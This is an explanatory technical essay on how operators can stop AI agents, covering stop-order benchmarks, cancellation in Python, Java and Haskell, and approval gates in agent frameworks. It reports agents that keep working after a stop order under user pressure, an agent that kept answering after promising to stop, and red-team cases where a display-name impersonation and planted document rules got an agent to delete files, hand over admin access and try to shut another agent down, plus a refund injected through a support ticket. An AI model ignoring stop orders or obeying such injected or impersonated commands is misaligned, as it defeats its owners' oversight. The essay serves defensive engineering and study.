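In most tests of a plain stop order, agents obey it. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models as agents with simulated tools. In 67 of the 1,072 scenarios, somebody orders the agent to stop, pause or cancel before a pending step, for instance in a warehouse or a system that dispenses medication. Another model then plays a user who presses the agent to carry on because a deadline is near or the work is almost done. This user is not allowed to claim falsely that someone has lifted the order. The agent fails if it continues the work, even if it acknowledges the order.

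Llama 4 Maverick, one of four models used as judges, scored the agents as failing in 12.3% of these runs on average. Most of those failures came from Llama 3.3 70B, which failed in 91.0% of its runs. The other eleven models averaged about 5%, and GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never failed. The average failure rate across all the risks in the benchmark was 47.1%, so a clear order to stop is among the things these models handle best.

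Agents may handle corrections less well. The same judge found failures in 84.7% of the runs in which the agent should have changed course after a correction. GPT-5.4, the main judge, put such failures among the rarer ones, so the true rate is uncertain. Such a failure would matter to somebody in Yue's position, because a model may take "Do not do that" as a correction and delete the same emails with a different command.

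Jia and colleagues examined four of the failures to stop. The agent didn't go wrong in its first two turns in any of them, which suggests that it gave way to repeated pressure. The scenarios were not designed to detect deliberate resistance to shutdown. They recommend an "interrupt latch" that the model can't bypass and that disables the tools for continuing the work. The latch is a flag in the harness that also stays set until somebody with authority clears it.

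A website operator who wants to stop somebody else's agent can act only through the page it reads, with no flag to set or chat window to type in. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how well text on a page can stop an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web agents 550 harmful prompts, such as requests to collect people's personal data, and places a stop text in the second page of each run. Every agent still running at that point receives the text, so the results measure only compliance. A real website would stop a smaller share of agents, because some would never load the text.

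Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of text and counted how often an agent that had got as far as the text halted at once:

| Text on the page | Agents that halted at once | Harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| Learned text that leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Handwritten order to stop | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning that cites computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.60% |
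| String of characters optimised by algorithm | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The halting rates are averages over several models and setups, and the models differed widely. Across the four texts, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Gemma 4 halted 8.9%. When the agent's standing instructions told it to ignore these texts, as a malicious owner's instructions presumably would, the learned text stopped it 16.4% of the time and the handwritten order 7.7%.

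The last column shows a worse problem with this kind of stop. The handwritten order halted fewer than half of the hostile agents, but it caused nearly all of the 250 harmless tasks to fail. It works because the model obeys text from a source with no authority over it, so it works on well-behaved agents too. Any supplier could halt an invoice agent that obeyed such text by putting a stop order in the small print of an invoice.

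### Stops from the wrong person

An agent can also stop for the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where Ash and the researcher had already talked, Ash saw that the user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There it trusted the display name and accepted an order to shut down the system.

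It is unclear how far the shutdown went. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that the agent complied, but in a screenshot caption they write only that it "begins preparing" the shutdown. The stranger did get the agent to delete its memory and tool settings files and hand over administrative access. In another case, a researcher planted rules in a shared document that Ash consulted, and Ash then emailed another agent to try to make it shut down.

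Ash also could not stop responding when it had promised to. A researcher whose name it had published without permission pressed it for repeated concessions until it agreed to leave the server. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but still answered whenever somebody new addressed it. A reply without tool calls ends a run at line 7, but the next message starts another, and the model had no tool to prevent this. Ash stayed on the server after its real owner told it, more than an hour later, that it could.

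Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but it leaves the check to the model, and Yue's case shows that instructions can fail. It is safer to have the harness compare the ID before it sets the flag. OpenClaw's cancellation path checks whether the person is allowed to cancel the run. How strict the check should be depends on what the stop does. If it only pauses payments, everyone in the accounts office could be allowed to use it, since a needless pause does little harm and the first person to notice a mistake may not be the owner. Restarting the agent or deleting its memory should require more authority.

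### What the wait buys

A cooperative stop takes longer, but it ends the run at a point the programmer chose. At line 3, no tool call is under way, the record holds a result for every call the model requested, and the cleanup at line 10 still runs. When OpenClaw skips calls, it still records a result for each one to inform the model that the tool did not run. A later run can therefore distinguish finished work from work that never began. Similarly, in the scenarios of Jia and colleagues, an agent behaves safely if it holds its pending operations, saves a checkpoint, reports where it stopped and waits for explicit permission to resume.

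Suppose the invoice agent checks its flag before each invoice, and somebody sets the flag while the third payment is going through. The agent finishes the payment, enters it in the books and leaves the loop within 4 seconds. Line 10 records that it has paid and booked three invoices and has not started the other two. The next run can begin with the fourth invoice without anyone having to call the bank.

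## What happens when the stop is an exception thrown into the loop?

The harness does not read the invoice agent's flag while it waits for the model or the bank. An asynchronous exception can interrupt that wait because another task or thread (one of several strands of execution in a program) throws it into the running code, which does not control when it arrives. The exception then travels outward through the surrounding handlers and cleanup code.

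### Cancelling the invoice agent

Python's asyncio library runs many tasks in a single thread. A scheduler runs one task until it has to wait at an `await`, then gives another task its turn. Written for asyncio, and without the stop flag, the agent loop looks like this:

```
async def agent(messages):
    try:
        while True:
            reply = await model(messages)
            messages.append(reply)
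            if not reply.tool_calls:
                break
            for call in reply.tool_calls:
                result = await run(call)
                messages.append(result)
    except asyncio.CancelledError:
        messages.append("stopped by the operator")
        raise
    finally:
        save(messages)
```

Suppose a stop button calls `task.cancel()` while the agent is waiting for the bank to answer its third payment request.

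1. `cancel()` returns `True` at once. It has only scheduled the exception, so the agent hasn't stopped yet.
2. On its next cycle, the scheduler raises `CancelledError` at the `await` where the agent is waiting, somewhere inside `run`.
3. `run` ends without returning a result. Python skips the line that would have recorded it, and all the remaining calls.
4. The `except` block notes the stop, and its `raise` sends the exception on.
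5. The `finally` block saves the record.
6. The exception leaves `agent`, and Python marks the task as cancelled. Any code that was awaiting the task receives a `CancelledError` too.

All this normally takes a fraction of a second, whereas the flag at line 3 could take 26 seconds. The trouble is in step 3. The payment request had already gone to the bank, and the record now contains a request with no result. What the stop leaves behind depends on where the agent was waiting:

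| The agent was waiting for | State of the current invoice | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | No invoice in progress | The reply |
| The bank's answer | Perhaps paid, not in the books | The result of the payment |
| The books to confirm the entry | Paid, perhaps in the books | The result of the entry |

With the timings used earlier, an invoice is in progress for 20 of every 26 seconds. An exception thrown at a random moment therefore has a 77% chance of leaving an invoice that somebody has to check, while a flag checked before each invoice leaves none.

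The harness can have most of both advantages if it protects each pair of calls:

```
pair = asyncio.create_task(pay_and_book(invoice))
try:
    await asyncio.shield(pair)
except asyncio.CancelledError:
    await asyncio.wait([pair], timeout=10)
    raise
```

Here `pay_and_book` runs as its own task, and `shield` keeps the cancellation from reaching it. The agent's task still receives the exception, but it waits up to ten seconds for `pay_and_book` to finish before passing the exception on. If the bank answers normally, a stop now takes at most about 4 seconds, compared with up to 6 with the flag, and leaves no invoice half done. If the bank takes longer than ten seconds, the agent's loop ends with the payment still pending.

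A tool that makes an ordinary blocking network call has no `await` where the exception could be raised. It also blocks the scheduler, so even the code behind the stop button may not run. If developers move the tool into a separate thread, the exception reaches the task waiting for the thread but not the thread itself, which may still make the payment.

A stop from another thread also has to go through the scheduler, because asyncio's tasks are not safe to call from other threads. Operating-system signals are even harder to handle. In *Cancelling a coroutine from a signal handler?*, Smith suggests having the signal handler start a new thread just to pass on the cancellation, the only method he believes is guaranteed to be safe.

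### Code that swallows the stop

A programmer can defeat the exception without meaning to. Here is a function that somebody might write to cope with an unreliable connection:

```
async def send_with_retry(payment):
    while True:
        try:
            return await bank.send(payment)
        except:
            await asyncio.sleep(1)
```

The bare `except` catches every error, including `CancelledError`. If the operator stops the agent during the bank call, the function treats the stop like a network fault, waits a second and sends the payment again. If the bank has already accepted the first request and doesn't filter out duplicates, the agent pays the supplier twice.

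Python offers some protection against this. According to the Python documentation, `CancelledError` directly subclasses `BaseException`, not `Exception`, the class of ordinary errors. An `except Exception` handler therefore does not catch the stop.

Once a handler has swallowed the exception, asyncio doesn't throw it again, and the task carries on. One trace remains, however. Each task has a method, `cancelling()`, that returns the number of cancellation requests, and that number stays above zero unless some code explicitly withdraws them. A harness can use it as the stop flag at line 3:

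```
if asyncio.current_task().cancelling(): break
```

The loop then ends on its next pass even if a tool's code swallowed the exception, provided that the tool eventually returns.

The second mistake is harder to spot. This version of `run` is meant to give the model a result for every call, whatever happens:

```
async def run(call):
    result = "no result"
    try:
        result = await call.execute()
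    except Exception as error:
        result = f"failed: {error}"
    finally:
        return result
```

The handler correctly catches only `Exception`. But in Python, a `return` inside a `finally` block discards any exception that is still propagating. If the stop arrives during `execute()`, the handler doesn't catch it, the `finally` block runs, and the caller receives the text "no result" instead of `CancelledError`. The agent loop records that text and makes the next call, so the agent keeps running.

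A `break` or `continue` that leaves a `finally` block also discards the exception, just as a `return` there does. The single-exit rule doesn't prevent this, since `run` has only one `return`, at its end. Moving that `return` out of the `finally` block fixes the problem, because Python then reaches it only if no exception is propagating.

In *PEP 765*, Katriel and Coghlan (2024) proposed that Python withdraw support for such statements. Katriel had searched the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages, about 121 million lines of code, and found 203 examples. Forty-six were in tests, mostly of tools that look for the pattern, and 149 of the other 157 were clearly wrong. Many of those 149 had the same form as `run`, with `except Exception` followed by a `return` in `finally`.

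Katriel told 73 projects about the mistakes still in their code. Forty responded within two weeks, and only two defended their code. Someone on one project suspected that the mistake was linked to an open complaint that the program didn't respond to Ctrl-C.

These cases are rare, at fewer than two per million lines, or about four in a random sample of packages. But one is enough to block the stop if it surrounds a tool call, and the search didn't count handlers like the one in `send_with_retry`.

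Since version 3.14, released in October 2025, Python has warned about these statements but still runs them. adamj.eu's *Python* (2025) gives the example of a function that should return a random dice roll but has `return 4` in its `finally` block. Python 3.14 prints "SyntaxWarning: 'return' in a 'finally' block", but the function still returns 4 every time. Python gives the warning when it compiles the source, not when it runs code compiled earlier, so people who install a faulty library will often miss it.

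Katriel and Coghlan considered letting an exception in flight take precedence over the `return`, which would have preserved the cancellation. They rejected the change because programs that relied on the documented behaviour could start failing in ways that are hard to trace. They also disliked that `return` would mean different things depending on whether an exception was in flight. When some users objected even to the warning, the Python Steering Council replied in its *PEP 765* statement that it had no concrete plan to turn the warning into an error. Harness developers therefore have to look for the pattern themselves or use a code checker such as Pylint or Ruff.

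### Why Java withdrew Thread.stop

Some exceptions can interrupt code before it reaches an `await`. When a user presses Ctrl-C, Python by default raises `KeyboardInterrupt` at almost any point in the program, which can end a runaway calculation that never checks a flag. Python still uses a flag internally. The operating system's signal sets it, and the interpreter checks it between instructions, so the program's author doesn't have to write the check.

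The exception may arrive at a bad moment. In *Control-C handling in Python and Trio* (2017), Nathaniel J. Smith describes a program that takes a lock, does its work in a `try` block and releases the lock in `finally`. If Ctrl-C arrives after the program takes the lock but before it enters the `try` block, or in the `finally` block just before the release, the program never releases the lock. Smith considers setting a flag for the program to check the only completely reliable way to handle interrupts, but warns that if the programmer forgets to check it, Ctrl-C can't stop the program.

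Java once let any thread stop another by calling `Thread.stop`, which threw a `ThreadDeath` exception into the target. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) calls this "inherently unsafe" because the exception released every lock the thread held as it propagated, even if the thread had not finished with the data those locks protected. Suppose a thread recording a payment has reduced the bank balance in the books by €1,800 but has not yet added the entry that explains the change. Calling `Thread.stop` at that point would release the lock, and another thread would find a balance that doesn't match the entries.

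Here the harm comes from opening the lock, whereas in Smith's example it came from the lock staying closed. A lock that stays closed makes the failure visible, because other threads get stuck. In Java, `ThreadDeath` ended the thread silently, and the corrupted data might cause trouble only hours or days later.

A programmer could in theory catch `ThreadDeath` and repair the data, but OpenJDK gives two reasons why this was impractical. The exception could arrive almost anywhere, so the programmer would have to study every piece of locked code. A second `ThreadDeath` could also arrive during the repair, which would then have to start again.

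Java's developers first advised against `Thread.stop`, which throws an exception into a running thread, in 1998. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, it has not worked since version 20 and was removed in version 26, released in March 2026. Standard ML, another programming language, had a similar exception for Ctrl-C and dropped it in 1997 because nobody could write reliable handlers for it.

In Java's replacement for `Thread.stop`, the stopping thread changes a variable that the target checks regularly, then calls `Thread.interrupt` in case the target is waiting. If it is, the wait ends with an `InterruptedException`. Otherwise, Java only records the interrupt, which the target can check later. Code that catches the exception but can't handle it should interrupt its own thread again so that the request isn't lost.

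OpenJDK's sample program ignores that advice but still stops correctly. It redraws a blinking picture in a loop, and its handler for `InterruptedException` is empty. After an interrupt, the thread redraws the picture once more, finds that the variable controlling the loop has changed, and ends. The exception only shortens the wait before the thread checks the variable. The same design suits an agent, although an extra pass through the loop is riskier when the loop sends payments.

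If a waiting thread ignores the interrupt, OpenJDK has no general way to stop it, though a program can sometimes close the network connection the thread is waiting on. `Thread.stop` wouldn't have stopped such a thread either, so Java lost less control over threads by giving up that method than one might think.

### Masking a stop in Haskell

In *Asynchronous Exceptions in Haskell*, Marlow, Peyton Jones and colleagues (2001) allowed exceptions to arrive at any point in a program, but let the program postpone them briefly. Most Haskell code computes new values without changing old ones, so a program can abandon a computation partway through without damage. Such a computation can't check a flag, because its result would then depend on something that changes. Marlow and colleagues concluded that Haskell needed asynchronous exceptions and could use them safely, whereas in languages like Java they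 are unsafe and other methods exist.

Data that several threads share still needs protection. Their solution, applied to the books and written in pseudocode, looks like this:

```
masked:
    old = take(books)
    try:
        unmasked:
            new = compute(old)
    except any exception:
        put_back(books, old)
        raise
    put_back(books, new)
```

In a masked region, exceptions wait in a queue. Only the computation is unmasked, and if an exception interrupts it, the handler restores the old version of the records. The handler is itself masked, so a second exception can't interrupt the repair. The mask also prevents an exception from interrupting the code between taking the lock and entering the `try` block, which could happen in Smith's example.

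Marlow and colleagues deliberately let exceptions interrupt operations that may wait indefinitely, even under the mask, until those operations get what they are waiting for. `take`, for example, may have to wait because another thread has the books, and if the mask covered that wait, nobody could interrupt it.

An exception can interrupt even masked cleanup. In the mailing-list exchange *RE: Asynchronous Exceptions*, a user asked whether this could happen to a step that prints "Test Terminated", leaving only "Test Term" on the screen. The answer was yes, because printing may have to wait. Marlow (2001), in *Asynchronous Exceptions*, conceded that programmers might need a stronger mask for waits they know to be short, and Haskell later got one.

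The first design also let a function called inside a masked region unmask exceptions without the caller's knowledge, because unmasking always worked, however many masks surrounded it. Its inventors had counted this unconditional unmasking as a strength. After a discussion in 2010, Marlow replaced the design with one that lets masked code restore whatever state was in effect before the mask.

The invoice agent can't use the same repair step, because it can restore the old books but can't take back the payment. It has to keep exceptions masked through both the payment and the entry. For long operations on data that a program changes in place, Marlow and colleagues recommend briefly unmasking exceptions at chosen safe points. For the invoice agent, those points are between invoices, where the flag check also belonged.

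Masking comes at a price: any code that can hold off a stop in order to protect data can also postpone the stop. If the longest masked region lasts *M* seconds and the cleanup takes *C*, the longest wait is about

*D* = *M* + *C*

For the invoice agent, *M* is 4 seconds if the bank responds normally. If the bank never responds and the code sets no time limit, *M* has no bound. The code inside the loop determines *M*, so the person trying to stop the agent can't control it. The language could deliver the exception after ten seconds even if the protected work hasn't finished, but then the exception might arrive between the payment and the entry, which the mask was meant to prevent. The data is safe and the stop is prompt only if every piece of protected work is short.

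Marlow and colleagues accept this limit. They say that they do not deal with "killing rogue threads", since such threads could use the same mechanism to ignore exceptions. (The language Erlang has a separate kill signal for this, which a process can't catch.)

### Reaching every child task

Cancellation in asyncio applies to a single task, and an agent may have several. If the harness starts each payment as a background task and doesn't wait for it, cancelling the agent's main task leaves the payments running. A payment may then go through after the caller has been told that the run was cancelled, which makes it an orphaned effect.

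Smith, in *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018), traces the problem to the way programs start background tasks, which he considers a form of `goto`. When a function returns, its caller can't tell whether the function has left something running, short of reading all the code it calls. Smith's remedy, in his Python library Trio, is a block called a nursery:

```
async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
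    nursery.start_soon(pay_and_book, invoice_1)
    nursery.start_soon(pay_and_book, invoice_2)
```

In Trio, a task can start child tasks only inside a block called a nursery, and the program can't leave the block until all of them have ended. If one fails, Trio cancels the others and waits for them to end before it passes the error on. A function can start a task that outlives it only in a nursery that its caller has passed to it, so the caller's code shows that this can happen. Smith calls this approach structured concurrency. Python's standard library has had a similar block, `TaskGroup`, since version 3.11.

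Smith's *Timeouts and cancellation for humans* (2018) describes Trio's cancel scopes, which apply to everything that runs inside them, including nurseries and their children. A stop therefore needs to reach only the outermost scope. Smith prefers scopes to the cancel tokens of C# and Go because programmers must pass tokens by hand to every function that might wait, and people forget to. At the time, even C#'s high-level network functions accepted a token but ignored it.

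After a stop, a cancel scope also raises the exception again at every further wait inside it, whereas asyncio throws its exception once. In `send_with_retry`, the bare `except` would swallow the first exception, but the one-second sleep in the handler would immediately raise another, which would propagate out of the function before it could resend the payment. The faulty `run` would still return "no result", but the agent would stop at its next wait.

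Lasting cancellation causes trouble for cleanup that has to wait, as when an invoice agent has just paid a supplier and must update the books. Smith's example shows why he wants it anyway. A program cancels a message because the other computer has vanished, and its cleanup then tries to send that computer a closing message. The cleanup hangs if the cancellation is a single exception, but a cancel scope makes it fail at once.

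Trio lets code shield such work from outside cancellation and set a separate time limit on it. Smith tells ordinary users that they almost certainly don't need this. An agent that moves money seems to be one of the rare programs that need it. The time limit is essential because it bounds *M*.

Structured concurrency delivers the stop to every child task, but it can't force a child to exit. In Trio, the exception arrives only at the child's next checkpoint, usually an `await`, and the nursery then waits for the child's cleanup to finish, however long that takes. If a child computes forever without a checkpoint, or catches the exception in an endless retry, its nursery stays open, which also keeps the parent and the parent's parent from exiting their nurseries.

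Python's `wait_for`, which runs a task with a time limit, has handled this both ways. Before version 3.7, it reported a timeout immediately, even if the task was still running. It now waits until the task has ended, so it can take longer than its limit. The newer behaviour is better for an operator because "stopped" then means that the payments have stopped, but the operator gets no report if the task never ends.

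In a mailing-list message about his essay *Blog post*, Smith sketched a compromise he called unfinished. A stop would first cancel the ordinary work, then give the cleanup a grace period before cancelling it too. But the second cancellation would still be an exception, so a child that had swallowed the first could also swallow the second.

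## Do the stop functions of current agent frameworks stop the agent?

Most developers take their harness from a framework, together with its functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run, so how well a stop button works depends largely on the framework. In July 2026 Khan tested these functions in six widely used open-source frameworks and found gaps in all six: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

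The tests measured the frameworks against four clauses that an operator would probably take for granted:

- B1, approval: while a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- B2, rejection: an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- B3, resumption: when the run resumes, it doesn't repeat effects that have already happened.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: once the caller has received notice of a cancellation or timeout, nothing more takes effect.

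The vendors' wording encourages these expectations. OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". In the LangChain forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked how to pause one part of a workflow while the rest carried on. The reply was that LangGraph's pause function, `interrupt()`, pauses the whole run.

Khan tested the clauses with a script in place of a language model. The script requested the same tool calls every time, so a model's odd choices could not cause a violation. Each tool recorded its effect in a log, which Khan then compared with what the framework had reported to the caller. For instance, if an effect appeared after the framework had reported a cancellation, the framework had broken B4. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

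### An action that runs while a person decides

Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool needs approval but its bookkeeping tool doesn't, and the model requests both calls in one reply. If the framework runs them side by side, this can happen:

1. The payment call reaches its approval gate and waits.
2. The bookkeeping call marks the invoice as paid.
3. The framework reports that the run has paused and asks a person about the payment.
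4. The person rejects it.

The books now show a payment that never happened. Khan calls this a sibling leak, because an approval gate pauses its own branch of the work while a sibling branch continues. It occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI isn't one of them, because it asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run.

The person can't prevent the leak by answering faster. In every failing test, the sibling's effect was complete before the framework returned control to any program that could pass on an answer. Khan tried pauses of zero to two seconds on LangGraph, and the effect occurred in all 20 runs at each length. In another test, the sibling sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

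LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds called supersteps. All steps that are ready run together, and the next round starts when they have finished. To find out which effects leak, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps. Each workflow had one approval gate and one to three steps with effects.

| Where the effect was | Effects that happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same round as the gate, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
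| In a later round, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

The forum reply was therefore right about later rounds and wrong about the current one.

LangGraph can cancel sibling branches, but it doesn't do so when one branch pauses for approval. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, another forum user, gui, wanted a safety check to halt an agent running beside it. According to the reply, LangGraph cancels the other branches when one raises an ordinary error, but its code deliberately exempts `interrupt()` from this rule. Removing the exemption wouldn't prevent every unwanted action, because a sibling may already have acted by the time the cancellation reaches it.

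How serious the leak is depends on what a developer expects the gate to cover. Khan argues that an operator who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait, and it does if the gate is on the refund itself, as the last row of the table shows. OpenAI specifies, for the JavaScript version of its kit, that a call awaiting approval doesn't run and that the run pauses at the end of the turn. But a developer would be wrong to expect a pause to stop everything else. The invoice agent's developer can fix the leak by starting the bookkeeping call only after the payment has gone through, or by putting a gate on both calls.

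### Paying twice after an approval

B3 fails in LangGraph and LangGraph.js because of how they resume. `interrupt()` stops a step by raising an exception, and after the person answers, the framework runs the whole step again from its first line. Here is a step that pays an invoice and then asks before changing the books:

```
def pay_invoice(invoice):
    bank.send(invoice)
    if interrupt("Mark this invoice as paid?"):
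        books.mark_paid(invoice)
```

The first run sends the payment and pauses. When the person answers, the second run sends the payment again before `interrupt()` returns the answer, so the supplier receives the money twice even if the person says no.

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents this behaviour. It advises developers to put effects after the call to `interrupt()` or in a separate step, and to make any effect that has to come earlier idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. It also warns against a bare `except` around `interrupt()`, which would catch and discard the request for approval, as happened to the stop in `send_with_retry`.

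A developer might want the step to detect whether it is running for the second time. Anthony asked for a way to do this on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*. There was no supported way, and the internal marker Anthony had found also changes when LangGraph retries a failed step.

Frameworks can avoid double execution. In Khan's tests, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK kept the results of finished work with the saved state and didn't repeat that work. LlamaIndex Workflows also avoided repeating finished work, by restoring its progress from the saved state.

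LangGraph can repeat work after a crash too. Khan reported a fault in which LangGraph saves a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in no guaranteed order. If the program crashes between the two saves, it may resume correctly on one computer but repeat the task and its effects on another. Several other developers reproduced this, and contributors have proposed three fixes.

### Effects that land after the stop

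Orphaned effects break B4. If the invoice agent's payment runs in a worker thread, the framework may report the cancellation while the thread keeps running and pays the supplier. If someone in the accounts office sees the report and pays the invoice by hand in the meantime, the supplier gets paid twice.

All five Python frameworks left orphaned effects when a tool ran in a worker thread. When the tool was written entirely for asyncio, the three frameworks that Khan tested this way cancelled it cleanly. LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation of an asynchronous tool, but the effect still occurred afterwards, because JavaScript offers no way to interrupt a running asynchronous operation from outside. Whether "cancel" prevents a payment can therefore depend on how the tool's developer wrote it, which the operator is unlikely to know.

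Some stop functions don't reach the agent. In a LangChain forum post titled *How to cancel a run correct !!*, a developer reports that the web interface's `stop()` function only disconnected the browser, while the agent kept running on the server.

A timeout fails in much the same way. The harness may also treat the timeout as a failed payment and try again. LangGraph has had time limits for single steps since version 1.2.0, released in May 2026. According to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), when a step exceeds its limit, LangGraph discards what that attempt wrote to the workflow's state and applies the retry rules. This can't recall a request that has already reached the bank. In Python, the limits work only for asynchronous steps. Khan tested version 1.2.7 with a deadline around the whole run, which LangGraph has no built-in setting for.

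This table gives the main results. "Yes" means that the failure occurred.

| Failure | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling acts during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such gate | Yes |
| Finished action repeats on resumption | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested | Yes |
| Effect lands after cancellation, tool in a thread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
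| Effect lands after cancellation, asynchronous tool | No | Not tested | No | No | Not tested | Yes |
| Effect lands after a reported timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but the report comes late | Yes |

CrewAI reports a timeout only after the overdue work has finished and taken effect, so the report is accurate but the caller waits past the deadline. The OpenAI Agents SDK handles synchronous tools better. It can't interrupt them, so it doesn't allow a developer to create one with a time limit, and the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

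An alternative is a durable-execution engine, which records each finished step in a journal so that a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, one such engine. It passed the resumption test, since effects weren't repeated even when a new worker replayed the whole history. But while one branch waited for approval, another still acted, and effects still occurred after timeouts. Cancellation worked only if the running tool regularly sent Temporal a signal called a heartbeat, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and timeouts this way and doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises.

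### How often models set off the leak

A sibling leak can occur only when a model requests several calls in one reply. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each. In every task, the model had one tool with a serious effect, such as a refund, and two harmless lookup tools. Of the runs in which the model requested the serious action, GPT-4o requested a lookup in the same reply in 14%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied greatly between tasks, reaching 75% for GPT-4o on a clean-up task and 34% for Claude on a transfer.

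The other three models scored almost zero at first, when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Their scores couldn't be a sign of caution, because they also never requested two lookups at once in 90 trials where only the harmless lookups were available. Through other providers, Llama 3.3 70B combined the calls in 8% of runs, a newer Gemini model in 2%, and a newer DeepSeek model in none.

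Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause a leak. Each model had 300 runs:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

That makes 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. The set-up guaranteed that the action would take effect whenever a model combined the calls, because the approval pause was on one branch and the serious action was on another. If the pause had been on the action itself, the action would have waited and only the lookups would have run. The count therefore measures how often these models combine actions on tasks that invite it, and can't be used to estimate how often a payment with its own approval pause would go through without approval.

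An attacker can make the combination much more likely. When Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

On more natural tasks, the pattern was rare. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The models often looked up several things at once but tended to take actions one at a time. Neither model added a harmless lookup to any of the 71 replies that contained a serious action, but GPT-4o combined two or more serious actions in 9 of its 52. When tasks called for two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to newer ones. They still show that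 a developer can't count on a model to take actions one at a time, and the invoice agent's two calls are an obvious pair to combine.

Public bug reports confirm some of the failures. Khan found thirteen direct reports from other people: six about work repeated after resuming, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. None described an action that took effect while its owner was still deciding. Some owners may not have noticed this failure, but the evidence for it comes from Khan's experiments.

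### What the frameworks have changed

LangGraph's maintainers were already working on parallel approvals. They had an open issue about steps with two pending questions. These steps ran again after only one question was answered because LangGraph didn't store a separate identity for each question. Version 1.2.20, released on 5 November 2026, gives each question its own identity. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also lists a strict mode that refuses outdated answers. These changes help an answer reach the right question, but Releasebot's LangGraph entries for 3 to 20 November list no change to what sibling branches may do while a question is pending.

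LangChain has also changed the approval component of its main library. Since version 1.4.6, the component can pause separately for each call, and LangChain plans to make this the default. But the component still pauses for approval only on calls that a developer has marked.

Another change in LangGraph 1.2.0 gives operators a more dependable stop. A program can request a shutdown from any thread, and LangGraph then finishes the current superstep, saves a checkpoint and ends the run. This works like the flag at line 3 and has the same drawback, since every action in the current round still happens.

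Eino, a framework that Khan didn't test, lets the operator choose when the agent stops. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* lists three settings: immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls. If the agent takes too long to reach the chosen point, Eino cancels it immediately and reports the switch, so the operator knows to check for half-finished work.

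LangChain's current documentation also advises companies that handle approvals in a separate system to have the workflow submit the job to that system, save the job's number and pause. When somebody resumes the workflow, it should treat this only as a sign that the person has returned, and check in the separate system whether the job is approved. This way, the decision doesn't depend on LangGraph's pause.

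### A gate in front of every effect

Khan proposes something similar for every effect. Khan considers a framework that runs several branches at once and has an approval gate that stops only its own branch. If another branch is about to act, the framework can make it wait for the person's decision, but then effects no longer run in parallel. It can let the branch act, which is the leak. Or every effect can require permission from a component that the framework's scheduling doesn't control. A framework could include such a component, but Khan put it in a separate program so that one gate can serve several frameworks and keep working when they change.

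The program, called SoundGate, is an effect gate: a tool must ask it for permission immediately before acting. Each request names the run and gives the effect a key, such as "pay invoice 4711". In simplified form, the gate works like this:

```
def submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    effect = (run, key)
    if run in cancelled:    return "refused: run cancelled"
    if effect in released:  return "refused: duplicate"
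    if effect in rejected:  return "refused: rejected"
    if effect in pending:   return "held"
    if needs_approval:
        pending.add(effect)
        return "held"
    released.add(effect)
    return "release"
```

The tool acts only if the answer is "release". A payment that needs approval stays pending until a person decides, even if a sibling branch requests it while another branch is paused. After a rejection, the gate refuses the same request every time. If LangGraph repeats a step, the gate matches the key and refuses the duplicate. If a worker thread keeps running after a cancellation, the gate refuses its request because the run is on the cancelled list, a rule Khan calls a fence.

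The line that checks for pending effects exists because of a bug. In an early version, a tool could resubmit a held payment and mark it as needing no approval. The gate released the payment but left the old entry in place, so a later approval released it again. Khan found the bug by testing random sequences of requests.

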